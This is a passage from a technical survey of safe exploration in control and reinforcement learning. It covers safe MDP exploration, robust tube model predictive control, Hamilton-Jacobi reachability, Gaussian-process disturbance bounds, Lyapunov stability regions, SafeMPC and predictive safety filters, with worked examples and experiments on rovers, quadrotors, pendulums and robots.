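A rover that drives into a crater it cannot climb out of has not crashed, but it will learn nothing more. Standard exploration methods assume that a way back always exists. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned the assumption into a requirement. The agent explores until a random recall time T, and then switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is safe at level p if some return policy satisfies

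Pr( the agent gets from x(T) back to its home state ) ≥ p

Home serves as a terminal set with one member. The probability covers both randomness in the system and the agent's uncertainty about the system. Moldovan and Abbeel express this uncertainty as a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the dynamics.

The definition requires a single return policy that works across those versions. Suppose a valley has one exit, either to the left or to the right, and the agent can't undo a wrong turn. Both versions have a way back, but an agent that doesn't know which version is real can't be sure of taking it.

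Replacing the belief with one average model is also unsafe, because doing so treats model error as if it were noise. Suppose a rover either can or cannot climb a certain slope, with probability ½ each. In the average model, every attempt succeeds with probability ½, so ten attempts almost guarantee success. In reality, if the first attempt fails, so will all the others. The rover therefore has a ½ probability of getting stuck, however many times it tries.

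Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter requirement that a computer can check efficiently. Their planner uses the average model but subtracts a penalty at each step for uncertainty about the transition. It first finds the return policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the most informative exploration policy that keeps the average of this chance high enough. This second problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which linear programming can solve.

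In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Without a safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the entropy of its terrain map, a measure of what remains unknown, by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with p = 0.98 and 35,975 with p = 0.7. Cautious exploration thus gained more information than unrestricted exploration, but too much caution reduced the gain. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as one with no safety requirement, even with p = 0.98.

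The guarantee depends on the belief being right, and it covers only the possibility of return. The agent may still cause damage on the way unless the planner adds a constraint against it. The guarantee is also weaker over a long run than p suggests, because the algorithm replans after every step and takes the current state as its new home. This means p applies to each plan rather than to the whole run, and the risk of getting stuck can accumulate.

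*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a safety check and a return check separately and together, again on Martian terrain. A rover that checked only the safety of each state soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Checking only whether the rover could return did not prevent unsafe moves. With both checks, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

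### One model for safety and another for performance

For systems that are close to linear, the tube and terminal set offer stronger protection than an average or a belief. The difficulty is that a tube needs a guaranteed error bound, which statistical learning usually cannot give. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, got round this by keeping two models. They assume that the known part of the dynamics is linear and that the model error g always lies in a known, bounded set W. At each step the planner chooses one sequence of inputs and applies it to both models:

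- The fixed model leaves out g. Its predicted states must satisfy constraints tightened for every error in W and end in a terminal set that is invariant under all such errors.
- The learned model adds an estimate of g, which can come from any statistical method, including a neural network. The planner uses its predictions only to calculate the cost.

The usual proof of recursive feasibility applies, because the learned model does not appear in the constraints. If that model is wrong, the plan may be inefficient but is still safe. The plan starts from the measured state, so the tube has no width at first and grows along the horizon. In the earlier one-dimensional system with K = −0.5 and errors of up to 0.1, the tube's radius is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, approaching 0.2.

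Aswani and colleagues tested the separation in flight on a quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors). They deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable, so that it learned a bad model, and the controller still prevented crashes into the ground. When the learning worked properly, the quadrotor caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it. The method also cut one room's heating and cooling energy by up to 30% on warm days and 70% on cooler ones. In a simulated jet-engine compressor, it performed as well as a predictive controller that knew the nonlinear dynamics, but needed 0.9 seconds of computation per step instead of 0.4.

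However, the designer sets W, and data never change it. The guarantee does not hold if W is too small, but if W is too large, the tightened constraints leave the controller little room and the terminal set may be empty. Further safe operation will not enlarge the terminal set.

### Safety as a game against the disturbance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the worst-case safe set for nonlinear dynamics in continuous time, ẋ = f(x, u, w), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x. The controller chooses the input u, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance w from a set W. As in the game of Bertsekas and Rhodes, the opponent knows the controller's current input but not its future ones. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The controller flies one aircraft and treats the other as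 the disturbance, since its pilot might do anything.

The controller wins if the state never leaves the constraint set. To make this yes-or-no outcome computable, the method gives each run a score. Let l(x) be a function that is positive inside the constraint set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, such as the distance to the wall. The score of a run is the lowest value that l ever reaches. The controller tries to maximise it and the opponent to minimise it. The *value function* V(x) is the score from x when both play as well as possible, so the safe set is

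{ x : V(x) ≥ 0 }

Mathematicians call a set of this kind a level set of V. To find V, a computer starts at a final time T, where V(x, T) = l(x), and works backwards through the equation

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) }

Here ∇V is the vector of V's slopes in each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The first term in the braces keeps V from exceeding l(x), since the lowest value of l in a run cannot be higher than its present value. The second term keeps V constant along a run in which both sides play perfectly. As T grows, V converges inside the safe set to a function that does not depend on time.

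The car with uncertain brakes has a solution short enough to check by hand. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed, u the braking effort between 0 and 1, and w the deceleration that full braking delivers, between 5 and 7 m/s². In the worst case the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so

V = d − v²/10

The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate uw, so V changes at rate −v + uwv/5. The controller's best choice is u = 1 and the opponent's is w = 5, which makes the rate zero, as the equation requires. At 20 m/s, V rises at 8 m/s if the brakes deliver 7 m/s², and falls at 20 m/s if the car coasts. At that speed and 45 m away, V is 5 m, so the car can coast for a quarter of a second before it must brake.

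The same function tells a supervisor when to intervene:

- If V(x) > 0, apply whatever input the learning algorithm proposes.
- Otherwise, apply the input that maximises ∇V · f against the worst disturbance.

The state moves continuously, so it cannot leave the safe set without crossing the boundary, where the second rule applies. Control engineers call this a *least-restrictive* law. The learner can use any algorithm and try any action in the interior. A digital controller needs a small margin because it acts only at intervals. For example, V falls by a metre in 0.05 seconds when a car coasts at 20 m/s.

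### Learning the disturbance bound in flight

The guarantee depends on choosing W correctly, and the designer does not know the right W in advance. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, 2014) proposed learning it with a Gaussian process. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) consolidated that work and tested an extended version on quadrotors.

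They treat the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function w(x) of the state, which makes it model error instead of noise. With the mean and standard deviation from the Gaussian process, the bound for one disturbance component is

W(x) = [ μ(x) − zσ(x), μ(x) + zσ(x) ]

with z = 1.96 for a probability of 95%. The computer then solves the game with this bound. More data usually narrow the bound and enlarge the safe set.

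The 95% holds separately at each state, so the bound is likely to be wrong somewhere. Fisac and colleagues proved that the system can still be kept safe if the bound is right everywhere along one contour V = α, with α between 0 and the value at the current state. The safe controller can then hold the system inside that contour, whatever errors the model has elsewhere.

Estimating the probability that such a contour exists requires computing a joint probability over many points, and numerical methods could handle only about 25. In flight, the computer therefore kept updating only the probability that W(x) was right at the current state, and handed control to the safe controller when that probability fell below a threshold. This check guarantees only that, with at least the stated probability, V does not fall at that moment.

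All the tests involved vertical flight in a room 2.8 m high. A separate controller kept the vehicle level, so the safety calculation needed only two state variables, height and vertical speed.

In one flight the learning algorithm started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so it produced no thrust. The quadrotor fell to the edge of the safe set, which was computed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s², where the safe controller applied full power. The two controllers then alternated near the floor. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after 60 it roughly followed its target heights of 0.1 and 1.5 m without having crashed. The interventions slowed learning, because data gathered while the safe controller was flying gave little information about the learner's own policy.

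Another flight showed that a learned disturbance bound can be too tight. After collecting data for 10 seconds, the computer replaced the initial bound with one from the Gaussian process, and the new safe set was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the online check kept it away from the ground. A bound from 20 seconds of data gave a safe set of intermediate size, and the check did not intervene again.

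In the last test, the researchers switched on a fan that was not in the model and that disturbed the quadrotor most near the floor. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though its safe set was computed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air. This is good evidence that a worst-case safe set needs monitoring in use, though it comes from one vehicle and one kind of unmodeled disturbance.

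The solver stores V on a grid, so the curse of dimensionality applies here too. The quadrotor's computer took about two seconds to update the bound and the safe set with two state variables. The same calculation with six state variables would take about six years, assuming 100 grid points for each additional variable. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) describes grid methods as often intractable for high-dimensional systems whose variables affect one another.

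Bansal and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the computation for some systems. One is to split a system into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately, and the other is a formula for linear dynamics that gives V at a single state without a grid. Hardware has also improved, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver for graphics processors on board a robot. Faster processors do not remove the exponential growth, and from 2019 on researchers also trained neural networks to approximate V.

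### Growing a region of proven stability

The quadrotor's safe controller came from solving the game on a grid. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) instead starts with a policy that works in a small region and uses data to improve the policy and enlarge the region together. It defines safety as stability, meaning that the system must stay in a *region of attraction*, an invariant set from which the policy eventually brings the state to a target, such as a pendulum balanced upright.

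The proof uses a *Lyapunov function* v(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The energy of a mechanical system is a common candidate. If the policy reduces v at every step from every state with 0 < v(x) ≤ c, then the set v(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction.

With a learned model the next state is uncertain, so v must fall even in the worst case within the model's error band. For example, if the policy is predicted to halve a one-dimensional state x at each step, with an error of at most x², the size of the next state is at most 0.5|x| + x². This is less than |x| whenever |x| < 0.5. If new data halve the error band, the region where v is proven to fall grows to |x| < 1 with no change in the policy.

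In general a computer checks the condition on a grid of states:

v(μ(x)) + L_v βσ(x) < v(x) − Lτ

Here μ(x) is the predicted next state, βσ(x) is the error band, and L_v is a limit on how steeply v can change. The term Lτ, where τ is the grid spacing, covers the states between grid points. After each check, the algorithm looks for the state and input where the model is most uncertain, among those that will keep the next state inside the region. It uses the current policy as the backup controller to get there safely, takes a measurement, updates the model and improves the policy.

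Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, every region found in this way is a region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of it. The guarantee requires dynamics without random noise, a suitable Lyapunov function, a safe initial policy, and known limits on how fast the dynamics can change and how complex the model error is. They also showed that the algorithm eventually explores as much as is safely possible, under the added assumption that it can reach any state in the region.

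They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, a neural-network policy had a much larger proven region than the initial policy and balanced the pendulum far better, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The theoretical value of β was so conservative that they used β = 2 instead. With this value, the error bound holds with high probability at each state separately but not at all states together, so the whole-run guarantee does not cover the experiment. The grid also limits the method to a few state variables, although the check can run between trials so that the controller does not have to wait for it.

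## 2018 to 2020: exploring inside tubes computed from a learned model

Berkenkamp and colleagues' stability check needs a grid of states, but predictive control does not. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), Koller, Berkenkamp and others in the same group combined predictive control with the same kind of learned model. They used the resulting algorithm, SafeMPC, to explore an unknown system safely. Koller and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning tasks in 2019.

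SafeMPC computes its tube from the learned model, whereas Aswani and colleagues had used a fixed error bound. As data reduce the model's uncertainty, the tube narrows, and the controller can explore further from its starting states.

### What the designer has to supply

SafeMPC assumes that the dynamics, f = h + g, contain no random noise. The measurements it learns from may be noisy, but the proof assumes that the controller knows the current state exactly when it plans. The designer supplies:

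- a prior model h whose slopes change at a limited rate
- constraint sets with flat faces, for the states and for the inputs
- a statistical model of the error g, with a factor β such that |μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for each component of g, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run
- a backup controller and a terminal set, also with flat faces.

In the 2018 version, the terminal set had to be invariant under the backup controller. The 2019 version allows the state to leave the terminal set, as long as the backup controller keeps it within the constraints from then on. Koller and colleagues concede that such a set and controller are difficult to find for general systems. SafeMPC never enlarges the terminal set, so learning only enlarges the region from which the controller can provably return to it.

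### How a limit on complexity gives β

Measurements alone cannot bound an arbitrary function between the measured points, so the theory has to restrict g. It assumes that g is a weighted sum of kernel functions,

g(z) = Σ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ)

possibly with infinitely many terms. The *norm* of g, which is the square root of Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), measures how complex the function is. Tall or abrupt bumps make it larger. The designer must supply a number B that the norm does not exceed.

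If the measurements contain no noise, β = B is enough. The prediction μ(z) is a weighted sum of the measured values of g, and σ(z) is the largest prediction error over all functions with a norm of 1. This largest error is proportional to the norm, so the error for g is at most Bσ(z).

Noise adds a second term. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues both use

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

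where λ is the scale of the measurement noise. The *information capacity* γ is the most that the measurements taken so far could have revealed about g if the learner had chosen them as well as possible. Computing γ exactly is NP-hard, but approximations with a known error exist. For many common kernels, γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, trace bounds of this form to 2010 work by Srinivas and colleagues on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the bound in 2017. Both versions tend to be so conservative in control that engineers replace β with a constant, and Fiedler and colleagues cite SafeMPC as an example. They object that a constant ignores the growth of γ, and that engineers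 cannot derive its value from any known property of the machine.

Their alternative uses the measurements that the learner actually took instead of the most informative ones it could have taken. For a Gaussian process whose noise variance is at most 1, it is

β = B + λ√(ln det(K + I) − 2 ln δ)

where K holds the kernel values between the measured points. Suppose B = 1, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and k(z, z) = 1. After 100 measurements at a single point, β is 1.37. After 100 measurements at points so far apart that the kernel treats them as unrelated, it is 1.89, and after 1,000 such measurements it is 3.65.

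The learner can compute this bound only after it has the data, but that is enough for a controller that updates its model as it runs. The bound still requires B and the right kernel. Engineers usually fit the kernel's settings to the data too, which the theorem does not cover. Fiedler and colleagues extend the theorem to some kernels that are slightly wrong.

### Pushing an ellipsoid through the model

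The error bound applies to a single known state and input. After the first step of a plan, the controller knows only a set that contains the state, so it has to predict where the whole set will go. SafeMPC describes each set by an ellipsoid

E(m, Q) = { x : (x − m)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − m) ≤ 1 }

with centre m and a matrix Q that gives its size, shape and orientation. Bertsekas and Rhodes had needed ellipsoids that fit inside the true set. Here each ellipsoid must contain every state the system could reach. For a planned input v, one step of the prediction works as follows:

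1. Linearise. Replace h with its tangent at the centre, whose slopes with respect to the state form the matrix A. Treat g as a constant, equal to μ(m, v).
2. Push the ellipsoid through this linear model. The result is another ellipsoid, with centre h(m, v) + μ(m, v) and shape AQAᵀ.
3. Bound what the linear model leaves out. In each state variable, the true next state differs from the linear prediction by at most d = βσ(m, v) + L_g·l + ½L_h·l², where l is the largest distance from the centre to any state in the ellipsoid.
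4. These limits form a box. Enclose it in an ellipsoid with shape Q_d = n·diag(d₁², …, d_n²), where n is the number of state variables.
5. Add the two ellipsoids. Their sum is not usually an ellipsoid, but it fits inside one with shape (1 + 1/c)AQAᵀ + (1 + c)Q_d for any positive c. A simple formula gives the best c.

The first term of d is the uncertainty about g at the centre. The other two terms account for the rest of the ellipsoid. They use the Lipschitz constants L_g, which limits how fast g can change, and L_h, which limits how fast the slopes of h can change.

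The prediction starts from the measured state, an ellipsoid of zero size, and repeats the five operations for each step of the plan. The resulting sequence of ellipsoids is the tube. An ellipsoid satisfies a constraint aᵀx ≤ b exactly when

aᵀm + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b

This condition resembles the tightened form of a Gaussian chance constraint, but the margin is the distance the ellipsoid extends from its centre towards the face. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the condition for every face of the constraint set, and the last one must also satisfy it for every face of the terminal set.

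Such tubes grow quickly if the plan fixes its inputs in advance. For example, in the one-dimensional system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + g, with βσ = 0.05 everywhere and L_g = 0.2, the radius r becomes r + 0.2r + 0.05 at each step. Over five steps it reaches 0.05, 0.11, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.37.

SafeMPC slows this growth with the feedback rule from tube-based predictive control, u = v + K(x − m). With K = −0.5, the radius becomes about 0.72r + 0.05 and never exceeds 0.18. But if L_g were 0.5, the tube would grow without limit even with this feedback. Optimising K as well as v proved difficult, so in the experiments Koller and colleagues fixed K beforehand and optimised only v.

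The limit L_g is awkward to use because it describes an unknown function. The 2019 paper adds a second version of the tube that linearises the learned model μ as well. This version needs Lipschitz constants only for h, μ and σ, all of which a computer can evaluate, and it can give a narrower tube.

### The stored way back

At each time step, the controller does the following:

1. It searches for the cheapest plan whose tube satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set.
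2. If it finds one, it stores the plan and applies the first input.
3. If it finds none, it returns to the stored plan, deletes the input it has already applied, appends the backup controller at the end, and applies the next input.
4. It updates the model with the observed transition.

The classical proof of recursive feasibility shows that the stored plan, extended by one step of the backup controller, is a valid solution of the new planning problem. That proof fails here because the ellipsoid computed for the extra step is larger than the true reachable set and may not fit inside the terminal set, even though the backup controller keeps the real system safe. The optimiser may therefore fail to find a solution even when a safe plan exists, so the controller has to store that plan.

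The safety proof requires the error bounds to hold throughout the run wherever the controller relies on them, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. If they do, every tube contains the true trajectory. The remaining step is to prove by induction that the controller always has a plan that satisfies the constraints until the state reaches the terminal set, where the backup controller can take over.

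At the start, the state is in the terminal set and the stored plan consists of the backup controller alone. Suppose the controller has a suitable plan at step k and applies its first input. If it finds a new plan at step k + 1, the tube around that plan satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set. If it doesn't, the rest of the old plan still leads to the terminal set, because the old tube still contains the state. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the controller has a suitable plan at every step and never violates a constraint. This probability holds for the whole run, however many tubes the controller computes, because the tubes all depend on the same event.

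### Two plans that share one input

A worst-case tube is poorly suited to estimating how well a plan will perform. Assessing performance and ensuring safety also need different prediction horizons. A racing driver's steering before a bend affects the car's speed after it, so judging the steering requires predicting beyond the bend, whereas an emergency stop may take only a moment.

SafeMPC therefore plans two trajectories at once. The safety trajectory is the tube that leads back to the terminal set. The performance trajectory usually extends further ahead, approximates the uncertain future states by Gaussian distributions and is used to estimate the expected cost, but it does not have to satisfy the constraints. The two trajectories must share their first input, and the designer can require them to share more. The controller applies only the first input before it plans again, so no other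 input on the performance trajectory needs a proof of safety.

A simpler design would choose the best-performing input first and then replace it with the nearest safe one if it is unsafe. Koller and colleagues show how this can fail, using an agent on the integer line. At each step the agent can move one place left, stay, or move one place right, and its position must not be negative. Position −1 has a cost of −2, position 1 has a cost of −1, and every other position has a cost of 0. Lower costs are better, so at 0 the best-performing input is to move left. That is unsafe, and the nearest safe input is to stay. The same replacement happens at every step, so the agent never leaves 0. Planning both trajectories together makes the agent move right to 1, the best safe position.

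The example depends on the agent never learning from the corrections. An agent that noticed that moving left had no effect could try moving right instead. But the example shows that a small change to an input can cause a large loss of performance.

### How far ahead to plan a return

Koller and colleagues first tested exploration on a simulated pendulum much like the one Berkenkamp and colleagues had used, with a similarly inaccurate prior model. The learner began with 25 measurements from inside the terminal set. The pendulum had no explicit state constraints, but the requirement to end every plan in the terminal set prevented it from falling.

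In the first experiment, the learner could place the pendulum in any state before each measurement. It chose the state and input where the model's uncertainty was greatest, considering only those from which it could plan a return. The researchers compared horizons of one to five steps by how much information the measurements gave about g.

A horizon of four was best. With a horizon of one, the learner could only take measurements one step away from the terminal set, and it soon had little left to learn there. With a horizon of five, it was too cautious because the last ellipsoid was too large.

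A longer horizon can hurt because the computed tube widens with each step and must still end inside the terminal set. This can happen even though a five-step plan could consist of a good four-step plan followed by one step of the backup controller. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the terminal set reaches 0.3 to either side of its centre. Without feedback, the tube's radius after four steps is 0.27, so the tube must end centred within about 0.03 of the set's centre. After five steps the radius is 0.37, and no plan qualifies. If new data halve the model's uncertainty, all the radii halve too, and five-step plans become possible. In the pendulum experiment, longer horizons gave less information than shorter ones at first, but more once the model had improved. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon during operation.

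In a second experiment, the learner explored for 200 steps without resets. A safety horizon of four was again best, and five was slightly worse. Adding a separate performance trajectory, which the learner used to look for uncertain states five steps ahead, gave more information at every safety horizon except one.

### A cart near the end of its rail

The task in the 2019 paper was to drive a simulated cart along a rail from −2 to 2.6 while balancing a pole. The rail ended at 3, so the cart had little room to overshoot, and the pole was not allowed to fall to the horizontal. Koller and colleagues ran 8 episodes of 50 steps and repeated the experiment 6 times, for a total of 48 rollouts per setting. The model started without any data from the system, and they updated it only between episodes.

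The performance trajectory used a cost that levels off far from the goal. In that region, a wide spread of predicted positions has a lower expected cost than a narrow one, because part of the spread may lie nearer the goal. This encourages the controller to try inputs with uncertain results. Without a performance trajectory, SafeMPC found no reasonable way to do the task.

SafeMPC used a safety horizon of two steps. The controller it was compared with had the same performance trajectory, with chance constraints at each step, but no safety trajectory.

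| Performance horizon | Rollouts failed, chance constraints | Rollouts failed, SafeMPC | Final cost, chance constraints | Final cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The percentages for the chance-constrained controller correspond to 42, 5 and 9 failures. With a horizon of 5, the controller did not account for effects on safety beyond the end of the plan. With a horizon of 15, the optimiser seemed to have trouble finding a plan that met the constraints, and the controller had no backup plan.

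SafeMPC's cost was roughly four times that of the chance-constrained controller at the two shorter horizons, but only 7% higher at the longest. These costs are averages over the successful rollouts of the last episode, so they don't reflect the chance-constrained controller's crashes.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show which part of SafeMPC prevented the crashes, because the other controller lacked a worst-case tube, a terminal set and a stored plan for returning to safety. A chance-constrained planner with a terminal set and a stored plan might have avoided many of the failures. The sample is also small. If SafeMPC failed in 6% of rollouts, it would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 48 without a failure.

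The experiments also departed from the theory in two ways. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, Koller and colleagues set β = 2, so the whole-run guarantee does not cover the results. They also designed the cart's backup controller from the true system, which a real designer would not know. In the 2018 pendulum study, they designed the backup controller from the inaccurate prior model but still took the terminal set from the true region in which that controller works.

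A longer safety horizon did not help much with the cart either. Performance improved fairly steadily over the episodes with horizons of one and two steps, but fluctuated with three and four. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer return plans allowed more aggressive manoeuvres, after which the controller had to use its stored plan more often.

### The same unknown at every step

SafeMPC computes each ellipsoid from the previous one alone. Lew, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) that this makes the tube far too wide when the unknown part of the dynamics stays constant, such as the unknown mass of a payload that a robot has picked up.

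In the system x(k+1) = x(k) + θu(k), θ is an unknown constant between 0.8 and 1.2. The system starts at 0, and the plan applies an input of 1 and then −1. The second input cancels the first for any value of θ, so the system returns to 0. A tube that takes the worst case separately at each step allows θ to be 1.2 in the first step and 0.8 in the second, or the reverse, so it gives a final range from −0.4 to 0.4.

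Lew and colleagues instead define the reachable set by choosing one value of θ, following it through the whole plan, and collecting the results for all plausible values. Their model of each component of g is

gᵢ(x, u) = θᵢᵀ φᵢ(x, u)

where φᵢ is a neural network with several outputs and θᵢ holds the weights that combine them. Before deployment, they train the networks on data from many variants of the system, for example with different payloads. This is a form of *meta-learning*, which prepares a model to adapt quickly to a new case. During operation only the weights θᵢ change, and ordinary Bayesian linear regression updates them.

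The regression gives an estimate θ̄ᵢ and a matrix Λᵢ that grows as data arrive. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid,

(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)ᵀ Λᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ) ≤ βᵢ²

and a formula gives a βᵢ for which the true weights lie in this ellipsoid at all times, for every component, with probability at least 1 − δ. Like the bound of Fiedler and colleagues, this βᵢ depends on the data the learner has actually collected. Lew and colleagues found it small enough to use without replacing it by a guess. It rests on two assumptions: some choice of weights must reproduce the true dynamics exactly, and the initial uncertainty about the weights must be large enough. Engineers can test both on held-out data before deployment.

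The method also allows random noise in the dynamics, as long as the noise is bounded. The terminal set must be invariant under the backup controller for every possible disturbance and every variant of the system. Noise then adds no risk beyond δ, however long the robot operates.

SafeMPC needs a safe return plan but not a safe route to the goal. The method of Lew and colleagues separates the two tasks:

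1. Try to plan a trajectory to the goal whose whole tube satisfies the constraints. If one exists, follow it.
2. Otherwise, plan trajectories of several lengths that gather information and end in the terminal set. Follow the one that promises the most information.
3. Update the weights and return to the first step.

Exploration can always continue because the robot begins each attempt in the terminal set, where one step of the backup controller is already an acceptable plan. The robot therefore stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ even if it never reaches the goal, for instance because an obstacle blocks the only path. The proof does not guarantee that exploration will eventually make the goal reachable.

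Reachable sets are too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so Lew and colleagues approximate them. They randomly draw weights and disturbances from sets of plausible values, simulate the plan for each draw, and take the smallest convex set that contains the results. This avoids the excess width of SafeMPC's ellipsoids, which they judged too wide for the robot to ever find a safe route to the goal. But a finite sample can miss the most extreme trajectories, so the approximate tube can be too narrow, and the guarantee covers only the exact sets.

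They tested the method on 250 simulated problems in which a free-flying robot carried an unknown payload past obstacles. The total mass was between 25 and 60 kg, and the payload could shift the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. A run counted as a success if the robot satisfied every constraint and reached the goal. The success rate was 93.2% when the theory required 90%, 90.5% when it required 80%, and 88.8% when it required 50%.

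Further tests showed that success depends heavily on the model. A planner that ignored uncertainty about the payload succeeded in only 20% of runs with low noise and 37% with high noise. Replacing the trained networks with random features gave success rates of 60% and 54%, below the 90% the theory required, probably because no choice of weights could reproduce the true dynamics.

With low noise and 1,000 samples per tube, the full method succeeded in about 93% of runs whether δ was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining failures came from sampled tubes that were too narrow. If so, a designer cannot reach 99% reliability by lowering δ alone.

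They also tried the method on a real robot of about 16 kg that floats on air bearings over a granite table. Each thruster could apply at most 0.4 N, and the table had a slight tilt that the robot had to discover. In one representative run, the robot first explored with almost no thrust because, with its mass still uncertain, stronger inputs would have widened the tube. This revealed the tilt, and two more exploratory trajectories with stronger thrust gave information about the robot's mass and inertia. The robot then reached the goal without violating a constraint.

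In other runs the robot failed to reach the goal, for example because noisy measurements had made the model inaccurate or the gas tanks were running low. The planner then found no route, and the robot kept exploring safely within its terminal set. Planning was slow, taking about five seconds for each round of exploration, during which a simple controller held the robot in place.

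## 2018 to 2022: certifying the actions of any learning algorithm

SafeMPC and the method of Lew and colleagues choose the machine's actions by planning with a learned model, so their guarantees cover only that kind of controller. They don't extend to a neural-network policy trained by trial and error, a learner that can measure its reward but has no formula for it, or a human driver.

From 2018 on, researchers at ETH Zurich separated safety from performance. In their design, any learner or person can propose an action. A *safety filter* passes the action if it can verify that the action is safe, and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

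The idea of an independent supervisor dates back to at least 1998, when Seto and colleagues described a system that switched between a trusted controller and an experimental one, so that engineers could tune the experimental one on a running machine. The least-restrictive law of Fisac and colleagues also overrides a learner only when necessary, but it needs a value function on a grid. The filters from Zurich replace the grid with a plan that they recompute at every step. Like SafeMPC's safety trajectory, the plan can be short because it only has to lead back to safety.

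### One planning problem with two outcomes

Suppose first that the model is exact and there is no noise. At each time step the filter receives the measured state x(k) and the learner's proposal u_L. It then looks for a plan with states z₀, …, z_N and inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1} that solves

minimise ‖u_L − v₀‖ subject to

- z₀ = x(k)
- zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ, vᵢ) for each step of the plan
- zᵢ ∈ X and vᵢ ∈ U, where U contains the allowed inputs
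- z_N ∈ X_f, the terminal set.

The constraints are those of ordinary predictive control. The objective measures only how far the first input departs from the proposed input, with no term for the task.

If some safe plan begins with u_L, the minimum is zero and the filter applies u_L unchanged. The rest of that plan provides a way back to the terminal set at the next step. If no safe plan begins with u_L, the filter applies the closest input that can begin one. When the terminal set is invariant under the backup controller, the shifted-plan proof guarantees that such an input exists at every step after the first.

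The filter treats a state as safe if the planning problem has a solution there, so the designer never has to compute the safe set. A longer horizon usually enlarges this set. When the dynamics and constraints are linear, the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly and reliably. Nonlinear dynamics make the problem non-convex, so the software may miss a solution that exists.

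With this objective, the closest safe input can be a poor one for the task, a weakness that Koller and colleagues illustrated with an agent on the integer line. The learner has to adapt to the filter, for example by adding a penalty for interventions to its cost function.

### From linear systems to nonlinear ones

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed the first version of the filter in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*. This version handles linear dynamics with bounded disturbances. It uses the tube of Mayne, Seron and Raković, so the optimiser can start the plan at any z₀ within one tube radius of the measured state. The input that has to match the proposal is then v₀ + K(x − z₀), which includes the feedback.

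As in the 2019 version of SafeMPC, the terminal set doesn't have to be invariant, and the filter falls back on its last plan whenever the planning problem has no solution.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper, using a model whose parameters were wrong by 20%. They computed the tube from 600 measurements. The proposed input was a sum of two sine waves, chosen to produce informative data. Without the filter, this input violated the constraints within the first few steps. The filter prevented these violations and changed the input only near the edge of the safe set.

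In the same year Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended the idea to nonlinear dynamics with unknown parameters but no random noise. Data give a probability distribution over the parameters, and the filter plans with their average values. To allow for the error this causes, it tightens the constraints by a fraction that grows along the plan:

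εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly a controller can bring the system back to a planned trajectory, and ε sets the overall amount of tightening.

The filter also restricts plans to states and inputs where the model's error is small with the required probability. A single error bound for all states and inputs would have to cover the regions with no data, which would make the margins very large. The filter checks that plans meet this restriction as part of the planning problem, so new data enlarge the permitted region without a separate calculation.

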